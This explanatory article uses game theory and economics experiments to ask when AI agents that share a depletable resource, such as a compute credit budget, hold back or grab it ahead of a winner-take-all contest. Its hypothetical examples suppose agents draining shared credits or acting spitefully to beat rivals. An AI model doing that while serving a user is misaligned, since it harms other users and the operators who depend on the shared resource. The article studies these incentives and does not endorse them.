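# Cooperation among AI agents that share resources but may later compete

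## What does it mean to share resources before a contest?

AI agents are computer programs, most of them running on large language models, that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. As companies use more of them, several agents often share a resource, such as computing time, a server, a body of code, or the customers in a market. Each agent still has its own task, often from its own user. Researchers who study cooperation among such agents examine when they leave enough for one another and when they take as much as they can. Most of the tools for this research come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

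Suppose two engineers at one company each set an agent to speed up the same slow program. Both agents draw on one weekly budget of 100 credits, and every call to a language model, every minute of running time and every test uses some of it. Each agent needs 10 credits at the end for a final check, without which the company cannot use its version. On Friday a manager adopts the faster version and deletes the other. If the credits run out on Wednesday, both engineers end up with nothing. But the agent that has run more tests by Friday will probably have the faster program. This example is invented, but the budget is plausible. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) argues for a single budget covering every decision an agent makes, because large groups of agents will otherwise use up their text allowance, running time and test capacity.

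In this case, agents draw on a shared stock that they can run down, then compete in a contest that only one can win. There is no lasting record of how either agent behaved before the contest. Removing the contest would leave an ordinary problem of conserving the stock, and removing the shared stock would leave a simple race. If there were a lasting record, an agent that used up the budget in March might find other teams unwilling to share with it in April. Few studies combine all three conditions, so most of the evidence comes from settings with one or two of them.

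An agent can lack a reputation even though computers log nearly everything, because a log becomes a reputation only when those who later deal with the agent learn what it did and act on that information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by the AI developer's Frontier Red Team, observes that agents enter markets with "no reputation to lose" and that users can freely copy or repurpose them. An agent's bad reputation is therefore easy to escape. Within a group, agents can still have some memory of past conduct. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each player sees how many others held back in the previous round, but not which ones. Players can respond to the group's behaviour while the group lasts, but they cannot identify who failed to hold back.

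### The basic terms, in small numbers

An AI agent is a language model, or another learned system, that takes actions over many steps towards a goal someone has set for it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats autonomy as a key difference between these agents and older, more specialised software. Game theorists use "agent" more loosely, for anything that selects actions according to a strategy, and Willis and colleagues follow this usage. They ask a language model to describe a strategy once and translate it into code, which then plays the game. Their results are better evidence of how a model plans than of what it would do if it decided afresh in every round.

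A common-pool resource is a stock that several users can draw on, and whatever one takes is no longer available to the others. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gives the usual examples of a fishery, an aquifer and a grazing pasture, which renew themselves over time and are hard to exclude anyone from. The engineers' budget fits this description less well, since nothing grows back before the next week. Regrowth is often the benefit of restraint. In the two-player version of the resource game in Willis and colleagues, the stock starts at 8 units. A player who holds back takes 2 units in a round, and a player who does not takes 4. If both hold back, the remaining 4 units grow back to 8, so each player can collect 2 units in every one of the game's 20 rounds, 40 in all. If both take 4 at the start, the stock is gone for good and each ends with 4. If only one takes 4, the remaining 2 units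 grow to 5, so the pool survives but is smaller than before.

An agent cooperates when it holds back or helps so that the group does better, and defects when it takes the option that is better for itself even though the group does worse. In a social dilemma, each agent does better by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. One of the simplest examples is the public goods game, which Willis and colleagues also use. Suppose four agents each have one credit, which they can keep or put into a testing tool that all four use. A credit in the tool doubles in value, and the four share the benefit equally, so each contributed credit returns half a credit to every agent, including the contributor. If all four contribute, each ends with 2 credits. If nobody does, each keeps 1. But an agent that keeps its credit while the other three contribute ends with 2.5. Whatever the others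 do, an agent ends with half a credit more by keeping its credit than by contributing it.

Repeated play can change this. Suppose the same four agents meet round after round, and each follows a grim trigger, contributing until someone defects and never contributing again after that. A defector now gains half a credit once and loses a whole credit in every later round, because everyone's result falls from 2 to 1. How much that loss counts depends on the shadow of the future, the weight that later rounds have in a decision made now. Game theorists write it as a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A credit in the next round counts for δ, one in the round after that for δ², and so on, so the losses total δ/(1 − δ). Defecting no longer brings a net gain once this total reaches 0.5, which happens at δ = 1/3. One can read δ as patience or as the chance that another round will come. On the second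 reading, these agents can sustain cooperation if they have at least a one-in-three chance of meeting again after each round. The threat works even if the agents can't identify the defector, because they can see that only three contributed, but the punishment also falls on those who contributed.

Now suppose that all four agents know there will be exactly three rounds. Backward induction means working out the last move first and reasoning back from it to the present. In round three, each agent keeps its credit because no later round remains in which the others could punish it. Everyone can foresee this in round two, so a threat to stop contributing in round three deters no one, and each agent again keeps its credit. The same reasoning applies to round one, so no agent contributes in any round. This argument depends on the demanding assumption that each agent reasons this way and expects the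 others to do so too.

A contest can end the sharing of a resource. In *The tragedy of the commons in a violent world*, Sekeris (2014) models users of a natural resource who can seize it by force. In this model, users can no longer credibly threaten to punish each other with future over-use, because seizure ends the sharing in which they would carry out that threat.

Not every game unravels so completely. Suppose the two players with 8 units have two rounds left, and both will empty the pool in the final round. A player who expects the other to grab now does better by holding back, which yields 2 units now and 2.5 later, than by grabbing too, which yields 4 now and nothing later. But against a player who holds back, grabbing yields 6.5 in total and holding back only 6. The reasoning therefore predicts neither mutual restraint nor mutual ruin.

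### How the sharing bears on the contest

How the contest relates to the shared stock makes a large difference. In the engineers' case, the credits each side has drawn help decide who wins, because credits buy tests and tests improve the program. Economists describe such situations with a contest success function, a formula for each side's chance of winning based on what each brings to the contest. The simplest one divides an agent's own holdings by the total. An agent that has drawn 30 credits against a rival's 20 then has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If it draws another 10 that the rival would have used, the holdings are 40 against 10 and its chance rises to 80 per cent. Taking a credit the rival would have used both adds to the agent's holdings and reduces the rival's, which gives even a fairly patient agent a reason to draw early.

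Suppose instead that both agents already have all the test results they need, and that the winner's team inherits whatever credits are left. An agent that takes fewer credits now leaves a larger prize for whoever wins. With even odds, a credit left in the pool is worth half a credit to each agent, while a credit taken now is worth a whole one. Leaving it there is worthwhile only if it will more than double before the contest, or if the agent has some reason to expect better odds. Sekeris's model fits this case, as does the laboratory version in *Can Violence Harm Cooperation?* (De Luca, Sekeris and Spengler, 2018), where either of two users can end the sharing, but doing so reduces the stock. As with the two agents, the users fight over what remains, but the rules then split it equally, so nobody takes everything.

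The contest may also be unrelated to the stock. For example, the manager might choose on Friday between two design documents that the agents wrote before they touched the budget. Drawing credits would then affect neither an agent's chances of winning nor the prize. The contest can still do harm if it ends the sharing. If the company shuts down the losing agent on Friday, that is the last round, and the backward reasoning applies. If both agents continue to share a budget the following week, the contest by itself gives neither of them a reason to grab credits.

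In real cases, the shared resource will often be both a means of winning the contest and the prize. For example, teams at a company might spend from a shared budget to improve their test results, with the best-scoring team receiving whatever is left.

### Getting more and getting ahead

So far the agents have cared about amounts. An agent can also have a relative goal, which is about how it compares with others. (To "value" something here means only that the agent's choices tend to bring it about.) Suppose one option gives both agents 5 credits, and another gives the chooser 4 and its rival 1. An agent with an absolute goal takes the 5, while an agent that values only winning takes the 4 because that puts it ahead. Biologists call this spite. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) quotes a definition of spite as the willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another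 more. It uses a measure from Morgan and Steiglitz, which is an agent's own payoff minus β times the rival's, with β between 0 and 1. At β = 0 only the agent's own amount counts, and at β = 1 only the difference between the two payoffs does. In the example, the agent prefers the 4 once β exceeds 1/4, so it need not be very spiteful to turn down the option that is better for both.

Whether agents can cooperate at all depends partly on their goals. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems of language-model agents into cooperative ones, where the agents share an objective, competitive ones, where their objectives conflict, and mixed-motive ones, where their interests partly agree. The engineers' agents are in a mixed-motive game as long as each wants a usable program. If each cares only about the difference between them, they have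 no common interest, because a gain of 5 for both leaves the difference unchanged. If each cares only about winning, the margin doesn't matter either, so an agent sure of losing on Friday would give up nothing it values by emptying the budget on Thursday.

An agent's conduct alone rarely reveals whether it wants to maximise its own total or its lead over others. An agent that cares only about its total credits will still try to get ahead if the leader on Friday receives a large bonus. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) gives the example of a market too small for all its firms, where outlasting the others becomes more urgent than this quarter's profit. The theoretical model in *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (2019) links plentiful resources to agents that maximise their own payoff, and scarce resources, where no groups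 compete, to agents that maximise their lead. Telling the two motives apart requires choices in which they favour different actions. *neuralFOMO* (2025) gives language models such choices and scores self-interest and relative advantage separately.

Relative scoring is also routine in training. *SAPO* (2026) describes a common method, group-relative policy optimisation, in which a model makes several attempts at one task and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Four attempts that earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 receive scores of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, before any rescaling. *DR$^2$Seg* (2026) notes that such scores always sum to zero within a group. The attempts come from one model and share no resources, so this scoring does not make them rivals. The arithmetic also does not show that a model trained this way will prefer beating others to doing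 well.

### Where agents already share and compete

Parts of this situation already occur outside the laboratory. Anthropic reports that agents are doing more work in shared code bases and markets. After seeing similar behaviour in real use, it ran an experiment in which three agents with incompatible instructions shared a server. Willis and colleagues describe an online service that limits requests and is used by many people's assistants, which are unaware of one another. They also note that programs collecting training data overloaded some small code-hosting sites. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) points to electricity markets, where language-model agents are beginning to manage competing generators and batteries. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date, a contest with one winner but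 no earlier sharing. Training could bring sharing and competition closer together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson considers it possible that developers will reward agents on a joint task according to how much each appears to have contributed, though public information so far shows only the training of subagents that work under a coordinating agent.

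## Why does an expected contest weaken cooperation now?

An expected contest gives agents two reasons to take more of the resource now. The units they take may help them win, and the contest may end the sharing before anyone can punish them. The example below excludes the second reason by assuming that the agents share forever. Its numbers are only illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

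### A worked example

Two agents share 100 units. Each takes either 20 or 40, the rest grows by half, and the agents split the result equally. If both take 20, the remaining 60 units grow to 90, and each agent ends with 20 + 45 = 65. If one takes 40 and the other 20, the remaining 40 units grow to 60, so the first agent ends with 40 + 30 = 70 and the second with 20 + 30 = 50. If both take 40, the remaining 20 units grow to 30, and each ends with 40 + 15 = 55.

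An agent that takes 40 units instead of 20 ends with 5 more, whatever the other agent does, and leaves the other with 15 fewer. This is because each unit left in the pool grows to 1.5 units, which the two agents split equally, so the agent that left it gets back only 0.75. Agents that meet only once therefore face a social dilemma.

Now suppose that the agents play this round again and again without end, with a fresh 100 units each time, and that both follow a grim trigger. Game theorists write R for the reward when both hold back (here 65), T for the temptation, which is what an agent gets by grabbing while the other holds back (70), and P for the punishment when both grab (55). An agent that always holds back gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that grabs gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). After multiplying both totals by 1 − δ, holding back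 is at least as good as grabbing if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these numbers the threshold is (70 − 65)/(70 − 55) = 5/15, or 0.33.

With a contest added, the two agents compete for a prize of 100 after each round of sharing, and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of their combined holdings. Agents with equal holdings have even odds, worth 50 to each, so R rises to 115 and P to 105. An agent that grabs alone holds 70 of the 120 units, so it has a 7/12 chance of winning. That chance is worth 58.3, which raises T to 128.3. The threshold becomes (128.3 − 115)/(128.3 − 105) = 13.3/23.3, or 0.57.

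In the final case, the agent with the larger holdings takes the whole prize, and a coin toss settles a tie. R and P stay at 115 and 105, but an agent that grabs alone now wins for certain and gets 70 + 100 = 170. The threshold becomes (170 − 115)/(170 − 105) = 55/65, or about 0.85.

| Prize after each round | R | T | P | Gain from one grab (T − R) | Loss in each later round (R − P) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
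|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 70 | 55 | 5 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 100, odds in proportion to holdings | 115 | 128.3 | 105 | 13.3 | 10 | 0.57 |
| 100, all to the larger holder | 115 | 170 | 105 | 55 | 10 | 0.85 |

The prize makes grabbing more tempting without making the punishment any worse. Two agents that both grab have the same even odds as two that both hold back, so each still loses 10 units in a round of mutual grabbing. If δ is the chance of another round, the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). For restraint to hold, that average must be at least 1.5 without a prize, 2.3 with the proportional prize and 6.5 when the larger holder takes everything. A prize of 1,000 would raise the minimum δ to 0.90 with the proportional prize and 0.98 when the larger holder takes everything.

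Most real contests lie somewhere between a lottery and a certain win for whoever holds more. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005), a handbook chapter on rivals with no authority above them, describes this range with a single number, m. Each side's chance of winning is its resources raised to the power m, divided by the sum of both sides' resources raised to that power. At m = 0 resources make no difference, at m = 1 the odds are proportional to resources, and as m grows the larger holder becomes almost certain to win. An agent with 70 units against 50 has a 51 per cent chance of winning at m = 0.1, 66 per cent at m = 2 and 84 per cent at m = 5. In the example, the corresponding thresholds are 0.37, 0.68 and 0.80. How strongly resources affect the chance of winning can therefore matter as much as the size of the prize.

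### When the contest ends the sharing

In the example, the agents never part, so a grab always brings retaliation. In Sekeris's model, the option to seize the resource removes the threat of retaliation and leaves only one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no user gains by changing strategy alone. In this equilibrium, users over-exploit the resource while it is abundant and fight over it once it is scarce. They end up worse off even if the fighting wastes nothing, because expecting the fight has already removed their reason to conserve.

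De Luca and colleagues built a simpler version of this model that one can work through with numbers. Two users share a stock. At the start of each period, either can force a costly equal split, as in the laboratory version, and the split is permanent. If neither does, each chooses a low or a high rate of extraction, and the remaining stock regrows by a fixed percentage. A user's benefit in each period is the logarithm of the amount extracted, so an extra unit is worth less to a user who is already extracting a lot. Under this assumption, the best rate is always a fixed share of the stock that depends only on δ.

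| Situation | Each user's extraction, as a share of the stock | At δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose low | (1 − δ)/2 | 5% |
| Both choose high | (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) | 9.1% |
| High, against a user who chooses low | (1 − δ)(1 + δ)/2 | 9.5% |
| After a split | 1 − δ of the user's own half | 10% of that half |

A planner choosing for both users together would pick the low rate. Each user would pick the high rate if it looked only at the current stock and ignored how the other had behaved. If one user is holding back, the other gains most by taking 9.5 per cent once, given that both will choose the high rate from then on.

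These seemingly small differences compound. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the stock regrows by 10 per cent per period. If both users draw on the stock at the low rate, 90 per cent of it remains before regrowth and 99 per cent after. If both draw at the high rate, about 82 per cent remains before regrowth and about 90 per cent after. Over 20 periods, a stock of 100 would fall to 82 at the low rate and to 12 at the high rate.

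If a split always destroys at least 60 per cent of the stock, neither user wants one. De Luca and colleagues show that the usual threat, a grim trigger, then sustains the low rate whenever δ ln(2 − δ) is greater than (1 − δ) ln(1 + δ), which is true for every δ between 0.5 and 1. At δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.086 and the right side is 0.064.

An expected contest starts to weaken cooperation when the fight over a smaller stock would consume a smaller share of it. De Luca and colleagues give a reason to expect this in an appendix, where what the users spend on the fight comes out of the stock itself. Each spends (r − α)/4, where r is the stock and α is a constant that pulls the division towards equal halves whatever the two sides spend. Suppose α is 20. With a stock of 100, each user spends 20 and the fight consumes 40 per cent of the stock. With a stock of 40, each spends 5 and the fight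 consumes 25 per cent. With a stock of 20 or less, neither spends anything.

Restraint then unravels as follows:

1. A user who owns half of the stock outright can manage it well, because nobody else draws on it. A cheap split is therefore better than endless over-use. At δ = 0.9, the inequality in the model implies that users prefer to split once this would destroy less than about 23 per cent of the stock. The threat to over-use the resource for ever is no longer credible, because both users would rather split it when the time came.
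2. Restraint only delays the split. If the stock regrows by less than (1 − δ)/δ per period, which is 11 per cent at δ = 0.9, it shrinks even when both users hold back. Sooner or later a split costs nothing. Extracting 10 per cent of a private half then gives a user exactly as much as 5 per cent of the common stock, so the split is no worse than perfect cooperation.
3. In the period before the split, a user who grabs faces the same next step as one who holds back. Grabbing brings more now and provokes nothing that would not have happened anyway, so both users choose the high rate.
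4. By backward induction, they choose the high rate in every earlier period as well.

This is how a conflict that nobody can undo makes an endless game finite. Both users go on extracting forever after the split, but neither can affect what the other gets, so neither can threaten or promise the other anything beyond that date. The last period of sharing therefore works like the final round of a fixed-length game, even though no rule sets an end. In the case of the two engineers, deleting the slower program and shutting down its agent on Friday would have the same effect.

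The argument holds only if the resource becomes scarce. With regrowth above 11 per cent at δ = 0.9, the stock would grow under restraint, so a split that is worthwhile only when the stock is low would never become attractive. De Luca and colleagues mention the Cod Wars, in which Iceland and Britain clashed over Atlantic fishing rights between the 1950s and the 1970s, as an example of conflict over a shared stock. In their model, restraint collapses even though nobody expects to lose everything, so the result is more worrying for winner-take-all contests. Students who played this game for money also showed less restraint when a split could become cheap.

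### Why caring more about the future can make things worse

In the worked example, a higher δ always helps cooperation, which is the usual result for endlessly repeated games. According to the folk theorem, players who care enough about later rounds can sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, show that the opposite can happen when players fight over resources across time. In their model, conflict causes more waste when the players value the future more, when resources can grow faster, when the players start with more, and when fighting is more effective. Winning now makes a player stronger later, so players have more reason to fight now when the future is more valuable.

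McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, illustrate this with a short calculation. Two rivals contest a prize of 100 in every period, and each must spend 30 per period on arms to keep its bargaining position. If they settle, each gets half the prize minus its spending on arms, 50 − 30 = 20. If they fight, they destroy 30 units of that period's prize, and the loser drops out for good. The winner collects the remaining 70 now and the full 100 in every later period, and no longer needs arms.

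With equal odds, fighting is worth ½[70 + 100δ/(1 − δ)] − 30 to each rival, and settling in every period is worth 20/(1 − δ). If there is no later period, settling is worth 20 and fighting only 5. At δ = 1/3, both are worth 30. At δ = 0.5, fighting is worth 55 and settling 40, and at δ = 0.75, fighting is worth 155 and settling 80. In general, fighting is better once δ exceeds D/(A + D), where D is what one fight destroys and A is what the two sides together spend on arms per period. In this example, the threshold is 30/(60 + 30), or 1/3.

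The first threshold in the worked example was also 1/3, but agents there needed a δ of at least 1/3 to hold back, while here they need a δ of at most 1/3 to keep the peace. The direction changes because δ gives weight to whatever comes later, and that differs between the two games. In the worked example, the victim of a grab retaliates in every later round, so a higher δ makes grabbing less attractive. After a fight in McBride and Skaperdas's model, the loser is gone and the winner enjoys the prize alone, so a higher δ makes fighting more attractive.

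McBride and Skaperdas's calculation depends on the cost of arms. The rivals in their model cannot sign a lasting contract to disarm, so they together spend 60 units on arms in each further period of peace. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) examines whether rivals could avoid this spending by disarming under a grim trigger, in a model where one rival can also eliminate the other. In every period, two states choose how much to arm and then either divide a resource or fight over it.

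In the first case, two states share a resource of 100 each period, fighting destroys nothing, and neither state can eliminate the other. If both disarm, each gets 50 per period. A state that secretly arms a little against an unarmed rival can take all 100 once, but then both sides arm and fight, and each is left with 25 per period. As in the folk theorem, disarmament holds if the states give enough weight to the future. With a discount factor of δ, this requires 50 ≥ (1 − δ)100 + δ25, or δ ≥ 2/3.

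Now suppose that states sometimes get a chance to eliminate the loser of a fight permanently, at a fixed cost. A state that attacks an unarmed rival at that moment gets 100 in this period and every later one, instead of the 50 it would get under peace. The extra 50 per period is worth 50/(1 − δ) in total, or about 167 at δ = 0.7 and 500 at δ = 0.9. If elimination costs 200, only the more patient state gains by attacking. For any fixed cost, attacking is worthwhile if δ is close enough to 1. Caro-Burnett and colleagues show that peace can still hold while elimination is impossible, but that sufficiently patient states fight as soon as the chance comes. An observer who saw only the peaceful periods could easily mistake them for lasting cooperation.

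The model of De Luca and colleagues has a similar feature, although both users survive the split. A user who cares more about the future will accept more damage now in return for sole control later. At δ = 0.5, a user prefers a split to endless over-use only if the split destroys less than about 11 per cent of the stock. At δ = 0.9, the figure is about 23 per cent.

Armed rivals need not fight. *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell, 1993) models two states that repeatedly divide their resources between consumption and arms and decide whether to attack, and finds conditions under which neither does. According to Caro-Burnett and colleagues, Powell considered only strategies that depend on the current situation. Players who follow such strategies do not punish past conduct, so peace in the model depends on what each side could gain or lose by attacking now. McBride and Skaperdas add that the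 model leaves out bargaining, so neither state can give the other resources in return for peace.

Rivals can also cooperate partially. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models states that can limit their military competition, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows, because each must stay armed enough that the other doesn't prefer to attack. Arms deter attack but also use up resources, which makes peace less valuable to the state that buys them. That state is then more tempted to attack, so its rival needs more arms too. The engineers' agents could get into a similar spiral if each runs extra tests only to keep pace with the other, since the tests use up the credits that made sharing the budget worthwhile.

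### Where cooperation can survive

The hardest case for cooperation is a contest between two players who value only winning. Suppose the agents in the worked example no longer care about units, only about their chance of getting the prize. Each has a chance of one half whether both hold back or both grab, so mutual grabbing leaves them no worse off than mutual restraint. T − P therefore equals T − R, the threshold is exactly 1, and no δ below 1 can sustain restraint. The same is true of any contest between two players that always produces one winner. Their chances add up to 1, so whatever improves one player's chance reduces the other's by the same amount, and no agreement can benefit both.

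This argument fails if the contest may end without a winner. In the engineers' case, a program can win only if its agent has 10 credits left for the final check. As long as each agent still has some chance of winning, two agents that value only winning share an interest in keeping 20 credits in the budget, but not in saving the other 80.

Two rivals can both gain by cooperating when there is a third player. Suppose A and B hold 20 units each, C holds 40, and each agent's chance of winning is proportional to its holdings. A and B each have a 25 per cent chance, and C has 50 per cent. If A and B can each do the other a favour worth 10 units without reducing their own holdings, and both do so, the holdings become 30, 30 and 40. A and B then each have a 30 per cent chance, gained at C's expense. But they still face a social dilemma, because an agent that accepts the favour without returning it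 has a 33 per cent chance and leaves its partner with 22 per cent. If the same contest were repeated indefinitely, a grim trigger would sustain the favours when the discount factor δ was at least (33.3 − 30)/(33.3 − 25) = 0.4. In a single contest, a grim trigger would not work, and A and B would need some other reason to trust each other.

Cooperation can also survive if nobody knows when the contest will come. Suppose the two agents from the worked example care about units again and compete only once, for a prize of 100. After each round there is a chance q that the contest takes place and ends the sharing. The agent with the larger total holdings from all rounds wins. An agent that grabs once gains 5 units and a lead of 20. If both agents grab in every later round, the lead never shrinks, so the first grab raises the agent's chance of winning from 50 to 100 per cent, which is worth another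 50 units. But the agent loses 10 units in each later round, and there are (1 − q)/q such rounds on average. Restraint holds if 55 ≤ 10(1 − q)/q, so q can be at most 15 per cent. If only the latest round's holdings decided the contest, a grab would help only when the contest came straight afterwards, and q could be as high as 32 per cent.

If q is 15 per cent, sharing lasts between six and seven rounds on average. By backward induction, the same agents would grab from the start if they knew that the contest would come after exactly 100 rounds. On this reasoning, a short period of sharing with an unknown end can support more restraint than a long one with a known end.

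Caro-Burnett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for states that wait for a chance to eliminate each other. If fights destroy nothing and elimination is worth the effort, their condition for complete disarmament in the quiet periods is δ(1 − q) ≥ 2/3, where q is the chance that the opportunity arises in any period. At δ = 0.9, q can be at most about 26 per cent. Above that, the states can still limit their arms in the quiet periods but can't disarm completely. Cooperation is also easier if elimination is only temporary, because a loser that may return can punish the winner later, and the winner can't count on having the resource to itself for ever.

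The effect also depends heavily on whether the prize grows with joint effort. So far the prize has been worth 100 however the agents treated the pool. Suppose it is instead worth 100 if they leave 60 units in the pool before regrowth, 66.7 if they leave 40, and 33.3 if they leave 20. With proportional odds, an agent that grabs alone now gets 70 + 38.9 = 108.9, less than the 115 it would get if both held back. If its rival grabs, it gets 77.8 by holding back and 71.7 by grabbing. The dilemma disappears, because each agent does better by holding back whatever the other does. If the larger holder takes the whole prize, grabbing is tempting again, but the threshold is only 0.33, as low as with no prize. Mutual grabbing now leaves each agent 43.3 units per round worse off than mutual restraint, compared with 10 when the prize was fixed.

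This helps only if the agents care how large the prize is, not just whether they win it. It also matters who does the joint work. Skaperdas points out that rivals may prefer a settlement when their assets are worth more together. For instance, the winner of a war over territory may end up with land but too few people to work it. But in the chapter's basic model, the more productive country arms itself less, because it gives up more output for each gun. If one country is twice as productive as the other, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms, the more productive country acquires 71 per cent as many arms as its rival and has only a 41 per cent chance of winning. Skaperdas warns that this pattern does not hold in every version of the model. Where it does, an agent that puts its effort into enlarging the prize makes itself less likely to win it.

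The prospect of a destructive fight can deter players from arming even if they meet only once. In the one-round version of Caro-Burnett and colleagues' model, two unarmed states can divide 100 units peacefully and get 50 each. If one secretly arms, the other can refuse to settle, and they fight. When fighting destroys at least half of the resource, the armed state wins at most 50, so it gains nothing by arming. This deterrent doesn't depend on a later round because the unarmed state refuses immediately. But the unarmed state must refuse a settlement that would leave both sides no worse off than fighting. In the model, a settlement requires both states to agree, so a state that expects its rival to refuse loses nothing by refusing too.

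Finally, the outcome of the contest may depend little on what the agents hold. At m = 0.1, the threshold in the worked example is 0.37, only slightly above the 0.33 without a prize, and at m = 0 the two are equal. A company could come close to m = 0 by judging the competing programs on work its agents finished before they began to share the budget. But these thresholds assume that the agents meet again. If the contest removes one of them on a date both know in advance, each still gains 5 units by grabbing in the last round, and backward induction applies even when the winner is chosen at random.

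## What did people do in this position?

In theory, people who expect a contest over a shared resource use it up faster beforehand. Economists have tested parts of this prediction on students who play for small sums of money. The students' partners are anonymous and change every game, so nobody carries a reputation from one game to the next. No single experiment combines this lack of reputation with a pool that can run out and a later contest with one winner.

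### Taking more before a split

The experiment by De Luca and colleagues comes closest to sharing a stock before a conflict. Pairs of students at the University of York played the game described earlier, starting with a pool of 40 points that regrew by 30 per cent each round. A student who chose the low rate took 15 per cent of the pool. A student who chose the high rate took 23 per cent if the partner also chose high, and 25.5 per cent if the partner chose low. The option to split the pool equally and permanently had the neutral label "chance". After a split, the software extracted 30 per cent of each private half per round, so neither student made any more decisions in that game.

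The two groups of 58 students differed only in how much of the pool a split destroyed. In the control group it was always 60 per cent, so splitting was never worthwhile. In the conflict group it was 60 per cent of a pool of 40 points, 20 per cent of a pool of 30, and nothing once the pool fell below 25. According to the model, splitting became worthwhile when the pool fell below about 29 points, which would happen after one round if both students chose high.

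De Luca and colleagues found that the average rate of cooperation in the first round was about 24 per cent, and that it was 16 percentage points lower in the conflict group than in the control group. A split in that round would have destroyed the same 60 per cent in either group, and hardly anyone chose it, so the groups differed only in what they could expect later. Over whole games, students chose the low rate 10.9 per cent of the time in the conflict group and 23.3 per cent in the control group. That gap is harder to interpret because many pairs in the conflict group had split the pool and could no longer choose a rate.

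Other results point to expectations as the cause. Students whose partner had split the pool in one game chose low about 7 percentage points less often at the start of the next, even with a new partner. De Luca and colleagues also ran a version with 42 students in which the software split the pool as soon as it fell below 25. First-round cooperation was about 14 points lower than in the control group. Over the first two rounds, the difference was about 8 points and not statistically significant.

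The model predicts two rounds of high extraction followed by a split. Students in the conflict group did exactly this in 77 of 580 cases (13 per cent), counting each student in each game as one case. In almost a quarter of cases, they also chose high extraction until they split, but split only in round four or five. The paper's introduction gives 24 per cent as the share that followed the prediction, and its conclusion gives more than a third, which fits the sum of the exact and late cases. Nobody in the control group followed any of these paths. But the most common sequence in both groups was five rounds of high extraction.

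Students rarely held back, even where a split was never profitable. This may be partly because restraint took so long to be worthwhile. Two students who both held back overtook two who both chose high only after the sixth round. The first six rounds were certain to be played, and each was worth 30 per cent less than the one before. After that, every round had a 30 per cent chance of being the last.

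A split favoured neither side, so the experiment measures only what happens when sharing is likely to end. It can't show how much more the students would have taken if the points they extracted had helped one of them win the whole pool.

### Helping an ally who becomes a rival

*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) studied a contest in which two allies compete against a lone opponent for a prize. Everyone chooses how much to spend, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the allies win, they either divide the prize equally or fight a second contest in which one of them takes all of it. The allies share the effort against the opponent rather than a stock to conserve, and each is better off if the other pays for that effort.

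If the allies win the 450-point prize and divide it, each gets 225. If they fight over it, each has an even chance of the whole prize but can be expected to spend 112.5 points on the fight, so the average gain is only 112.5. An ally who foresees this has less reason to help win the first contest. For players who care only about money, the model predicts that the two allies together spend 50 points against the opponent when they will share the prize, and 18 when they will fight over it.

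The published article reports that allies anticipated the fight between them, put less into the joint fight, and then fought each other harder than strangers did. *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (Max Planck Society, 2012) reports that the two allies together spent only half as much as the lone player even when they knew they would share the prize, and less still when they expected to fight each other.

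The same three economists had earlier read the effect differently. In a working paper, *Brothers in Arms* (2010), they concluded that the coming fight did not discourage allies from spending heavily against the opponent. The working paper covers 240 students in Munich, who each played 12 rounds with changing partners. In the last six rounds, Ke and colleagues estimated the following averages for a prize of 450:

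| Average spending, in points | Allies will share the prize | Allies will fight over it |
|---|---|---|
| Each ally | 74 | 67 |
| Both allies together | 148 | 134 |
| Lone opponent | 137 | 165 |

The drop in the allies' spending from 74 to 67 was too small to distinguish from chance, and the lone opponent's increase was only weakly significant. On these averages, the allies' chance of winning falls from about 52 to 45 per cent, and the opponent's extra spending accounts for more of that fall than the allies' lower spending.

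In the working paper's questionnaire, 48 per cent of those who faced an internal fight said they had tried to spend less than their partner and benefit from the partner's effort, compared with about 32 per cent of those who would share. Average spending stayed high anyway. Ke and colleagues suggest that students may have enjoyed winning, wanted to reach the second contest, or spent heavily to show their ally how hard they would fight later. During the first six rounds, students spent more against a former ally who had contributed more than average to the joint effort, apparently because they saw that ally as a dangerous rival. This effect disappeared in the later rounds.

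The published article deserves more weight because it is later and peer-reviewed. But the change between versions suggests that the effect of anticipation is less certain than the abstract alone implies. A follow-up experiment supports the published account. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that allies were more likely to fight each other when a peaceful division would give them unequal shares, and that expecting such a fight made the alliance less successful against the outside enemy. Allies could also declare that they would not attack each other, but these declarations were not binding and did not make peace more likely.

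### A longer future

McBride and Skaperdas tested their calculation about settling and fighting with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using the same prize and costs. Each student chose "split" or "flip" once per match, and that choice also applied to any later rounds. A single "flip" was enough to start a fight.

| Chance of another round | Average payoff from settling | Average payoff from fighting | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
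|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

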